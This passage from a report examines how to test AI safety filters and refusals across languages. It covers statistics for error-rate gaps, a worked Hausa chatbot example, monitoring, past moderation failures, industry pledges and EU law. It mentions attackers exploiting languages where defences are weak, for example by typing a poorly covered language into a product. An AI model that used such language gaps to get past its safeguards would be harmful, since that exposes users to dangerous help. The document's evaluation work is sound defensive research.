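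A gap also depends on only two languages. For a summary of all the languages, *Harm Is Behavioural* points to a measure that Lum, Zhang and Bower proposed in 2022, which estimates how much error rates vary between groups after removing the variation due to chance.

### Why templates count as clusters

Test writers often create several cases from one template, such as a sentence with a blank for the name of a group. A filter that misses the sentence with one group's name will probably miss it with the others. Seven such cases therefore provide little more information than one, and treating them as seven separate results makes the test look more precise than it is.

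Shuffling whole templates in step 4 fixes this, because all the cases from one template then move together. Prompts by one writer, who may have a recognisable style, should also move together, as should repeated answers to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt ten times in each language, which measured how much the answers varied but did not give them ten times as many prompts. If every prompt has a version in each language, a tester can instead shuffle the results among the versions of each prompt, so that no language gets more of the hard prompts by chance.

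### The gap in Qwen3Guard

The hateful statements in the five-system comparison came from only about 20 templates per language, filled in to make roughly 140 cases. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 8.6% of them in English, the best result, and 77.1% in romanised Hindi, the worst. The Wilson intervals are 5.0–14.4% and 69.5–83.3% if the cases are treated as independent. Cases built from the same template are not independent, so both intervals are too narrow.

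The observed gap is 68.6 points. Shuffling whole templates 5,000 times gave a gap of 23.5 points expected by chance, so the excess is 45.1 points. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 produced a gap as large as the observed one. Ignoring the templates and treating the cases as independent would have understated the chance gap by about half, since the approximation above puts it at only about 11 points. Without Hindi, whose script might make it a special case, the gap between Arabic and English is 54.9 points, against 20.1 expected by chance.

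The excess of 45.1 points probably understates the true gap. The expected gap of 23.5 points assumes that every language has the same error rate and that only chance separates them. When two languages differ as much as English and romanised Hindi do here, chance has far less influence on which comes first and last, so subtracting the full 23.5 points removes too much.

The same calculation gives very different results for false positives. All the figures below are percentage points.

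| System | Gap in hate missed | Expected by chance | Gap in harmless flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 45.7 | 19.7 | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.6 | 23.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 39.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

For the two larger filters, the gap in false positives between languages is no bigger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's headline findings, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic most. PolyGuard's miss rate in Arabic is clearly high, but Arabic's top ranking for false positives, at 69.0%, could be due to chance. The paper's interval for that figure, 65.9–72.0%, is misleadingly narrow because it treats 882 statements as independent.

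An unremarkable gap also does not prove that a filter treats languages equally, because a test with so few templates could easily miss a real difference of several points.

### How many cases a test needs

If the baseline error rate is 10%, a tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 cases per language. These numbers are roughly the same whether the test covers 5, 10 or 20 languages.

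The tester needs that many cases in every category they want to compare. For the health chatbot in Nigeria, six languages, five categories of harm, and separate harmful and harmless prompts make 60 combinations. The test therefore needs 12,000 prompts at 200 cases each, or 48,000 at 800. Few developers could pay native speakers to write that many, so most will have to combine some categories and accept that they may miss a weakness in one of them.

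Both sample sizes assume independent cases. In the five-system comparison, building cases from templates made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large. Noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a test with the same structure would need nearly three times as many cases. The extra cases need to come from new templates, because filling in the old ones again adds little information.

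Defences with very low error rates need much larger tests. To detect a rise from 0.5% in one language to 1% in another with the same 80% chance, a tester needs about 4,700 cases in each. In the lower coverage tiers, a language may get only 50 prompts. Even if the defence makes no errors on them, the Wilson interval for its error rate extends to 7.1%, so a test this small can reveal a very high error rate but can't show that the defence is good.

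### Setting limits before the test

A developer should write down the highest acceptable miss rate and false-positive rate before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date will find ways to justify a measured result, such as an 18% miss rate in Hausa. The miss limit should be strict for severe harms and can be looser for minor ones. The false-positive limit keeps the team from meeting the miss limit simply by refusing more requests.

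The limits should apply to each language separately. A developer could easily meet a limit on the gap alone by making the defence worse in English, and a filter can be equally poor in every language, as Llama Guard 3 is. The gap is more useful as a warning that something specific to a language has gone wrong.

A language passes if the whole interval for its rate is below the limit, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is unclear if the limit falls inside the interval. The developer should treat an unclear language as failing until there is more evidence, because an uncertain defence puts users at risk, not the company. The rates should be corrected for the judge's errors before this comparison, which widens the intervals.

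The decision to release depends on how the whole product performs, but the developer also needs results for the model alone to know what to repair. The Frontier Model Forum advises reporting results by language, dialect or script, category of harm, method of attack and disagreement between graders. A business that buys a filter can ask the vendor for the same breakdown.

### When the average passes and Hausa fails

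Suppose the health chatbot's developer sets both limits at 10% and tests the whole product with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in each language, except Kanuri, which gets 100 of each. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Language | Harmful requests missed | 95% interval | Harmless requests stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 4% | 2.5–6.4% | 3% | Pass |
| Hausa | 18% | 14.5–22.1% | 6% | Fail |
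| French | 5% | 3.3–7.6% | 4% | Pass |
| Yoruba | 7% | 4.9–9.9% | 6% | Pass |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 6% | 4.1–8.8% | 5% | Pass |
| Kanuri | 9% | 4.8–16.2% | 3% | Unclear |

The average miss rate, weighted by the number of users, is 8.8%, which is under the limit. The false-positive rates are also within the limit everywhere. Someone who saw only the averages would approve the product for release, even though its defence would miss almost one in five harmful requests for 300,000 Hausa speakers. The miss rate is 14 percentage points higher in Hausa than in English, compared with a gap of about 4 points expected by chance.

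Testing the model without the filter helps to explain the failure. The model answers 8% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Hausa, and the filter stops half of those answers in English but only a tenth in Hausa. A Hausa filter as good as the English one would reduce the miss rate to 10%, right at the limit, so the developer has to improve the model's refusals as well.

Those repairs may take months. Until then, the developer has four options.

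| Option | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch in Hausa | Failures are serious and spread across many topics | Speakers get no service, or turn to a product with weaker defences |
| Offer fewer features in Hausa | Failures are concentrated in a few topics | The system must recognise Hausa reliably, including mixed messages |
| Send risky messages to human reviewers | Such messages are few, and enough reviewers speak Hausa | Answers are slow and less private |
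| Release and disclose the weakness | The shortfall is small and mostly affects users who can read the notice | A notice does not protect anyone else |

Suppose 100 of the 400 harmful Hausa prompts were about medicines, and these produced 60 of the 72 misses. On the other 300 prompts, the miss rate is 4%, with an interval of 2.3–6.9%. Offering fewer features is then the best choice. In Hausa, the chatbot could answer questions about medicines only with passages that a pharmacist has approved, and answer other questions normally. The developer should test this version on new prompts, because it chose to restrict medicines after seeing the results on the old ones. It should also recheck the false-positive rate, since a restricted chatbot may turn away a parent asking about an ordinary dose.

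Human review would work poorly here if the filter chose which messages to send to reviewers, because it gives low scores to the Hausa messages it misses. The developer would have to select messages by topic instead. If Hausa speakers sent 3,000 messages about medicines a day and each reviewer could check 300, the developer would need ten reviewers on duty, and people would wait for their answers.

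The developer should start with the restricted version in Kanuri too. Another 300 prompts of each kind would probably be enough to show that the miss rate is below 10% if the true rate is near 5%. If the true rate is 9%, the developer would need about 3,500 harmful prompts.

A severe harm found in one language affects the release decision for every language. If the defences failed to stop the model from giving real help with a biological weapon in Hausa, removing Hausa from the list of supported languages would achieve little, because an attacker could still type Hausa into the English version. The developer would have to hold back the whole product or block that subject in every language the model can read.

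Hausa speakers and businesses that build on the chatbot need to know about the weakness, but a detailed public report would show attackers which language to use. The Frontier Model Forum says the industry still needs to develop standard disclosure norms, and suggests publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping the test items private.

### Monitoring after release

The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model, filter, threshold or system prompt changes, because an update that helps in English may do nothing in Hausa, as happened with Qwen3Guard in Arabic. Between tests, the developer can track how many people use each language, how often the model refuses and the filter blocks, and how often users switch languages just after a refusal. A sudden increase in these switches could come from frustrated users or from attackers looking for a weak spot, so someone has to read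 a sample of the conversations.

Few flags in a poorly covered language prove nothing. This invented example ignores false positives:

| | Well-covered language | Poorly covered language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages per 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Share that the filter catches | 90% | 10% |
| Flags per 1,000 messages | 9 | 3 |

The second language has three times as many harmful messages as the first but only a third as many flags. A manager who assigned reviewers by the number of flags would send most of them to the first language, even though the second needs them more. *Harm Is Behavioural* therefore warns platforms not to conclude that a poorly supported language is free of harm just because the system flags little in it.

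Having native speakers read a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids this problem, but the sample must be large. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 500 conversations, the true rate could still be nearly 8 in 1,000. Sampling more heavily from risky subjects finds problems faster, but the developer should report those results separately from the random sample.

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known case of a company failing to protect users in a language its systems handled badly. For many people there, Facebook was effectively the whole internet. From August 2017, the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. *Harm Is Behavioural* recounts that an independent human-rights assessment, which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR, concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform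 to create division and incite violence. Facebook could not have relied on a count of flagged posts for warning, because its systems were weak in the language of the harmful posts.

In 2023, Amnesty International reported a similar failure in northern Ethiopia. It said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting the Tigrayan community, while its algorithms spread them further. Both cases involve people's posts on a social network. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders may be even less likely to notice harm that the company's own systems miss.

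### What developers promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, at an international AI summit in India, a group of companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among them, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The two commitments are to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen tests across languages and cultures.

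The promise on languages is loosely worded. According to the Indian ministry's description in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), participants will work with governments on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, while keeping "flexibility" over tools and methods. The aim is for AI to work well for more people, and participants could pursue this aim without testing whether refusals and filters work. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework. It gives a deadline only for the usage data, which are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

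The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the language commitment a massive step forward, but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically, tell the communities they consulted what has improved, and let independent researchers test their models without legal threats. Companies that give researchers access today can choose who evaluates them, an arrangement Bhatia and colleagues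 consider useful but insufficient. They also warn against testing a language without considering the context in which people use it. A health test translated from English, for example, might barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India.

Action since February has been modest. The Frontier Model Forum's July brief cites the commitments and gives more specific advice than they do on reporting by language. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers seven languages, including Hindi, but its headline rates combine them. A company could therefore meet its New Delhi commitment by building a good Hindi benchmark without publishing its miss rate in Hindi.

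A separate pledge followed on 21 September, when 60 signatories set a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, but not Meta. According to Pollard's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026), a secretariat will track each signatory's promises, though the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition.

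The Gates Foundation's pledge, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises benchmarks and progress reports. Its section on safety covers privacy, consent and control over data, and it does not mention testing refusals or filters. The foundation is mainly concerned about misunderstanding. Pollard reports its warning that a model could turn a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken into "thrown away water". A translation benchmark might catch that error, but it would not detect a model that understands a harmful request and helps with it. If the pledge succeeds without tests of refusals and filters, many more people will use chatbots in the languages where developers know least about the chatbots' defences.

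### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services (Article 34) and to reduce those risks (Article 35). Under Article 34, the assessments must take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. The EU has 24 official languages, so a company that tested its defences only in English would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

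The Act does not set a maximum language gap or a minimum number of test cases. *Harm Is Behavioural* recommends that regulators applying this law and Britain's Online Safety Act require risk assessments to report performance by language for a service's actual users. At present, a company could probably satisfy the wording of the laws with a much vaguer discussion of language.

These duties apply to few chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It must assess risks including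 illegal content and harm to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

Even for ChatGPT, it is uncertain how much the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function under that term, but this is unsettled. If the chat function were excluded, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT handles a Polish question about a dangerous drug when it searches the web, but not when it answers from its training alone.

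Other stand-alone chatbots have these extra duties only if they count as a platform or search engine, pass the user threshold and are designated. AI features inside a designated service can also be scrutinised through the Act's data-access rules, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. The Act protects people in the EU, so a Hausa speaker in Kano would benefit only if a company applied the same improvements everywhere.

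The data-access rules could matter as much as the risk assessments. Once the duties apply to ChatGPT, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and check whether the company's remedies work. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A Maltese or Latvian research group could then ask for error rates in its own language and calculate the gap itself.
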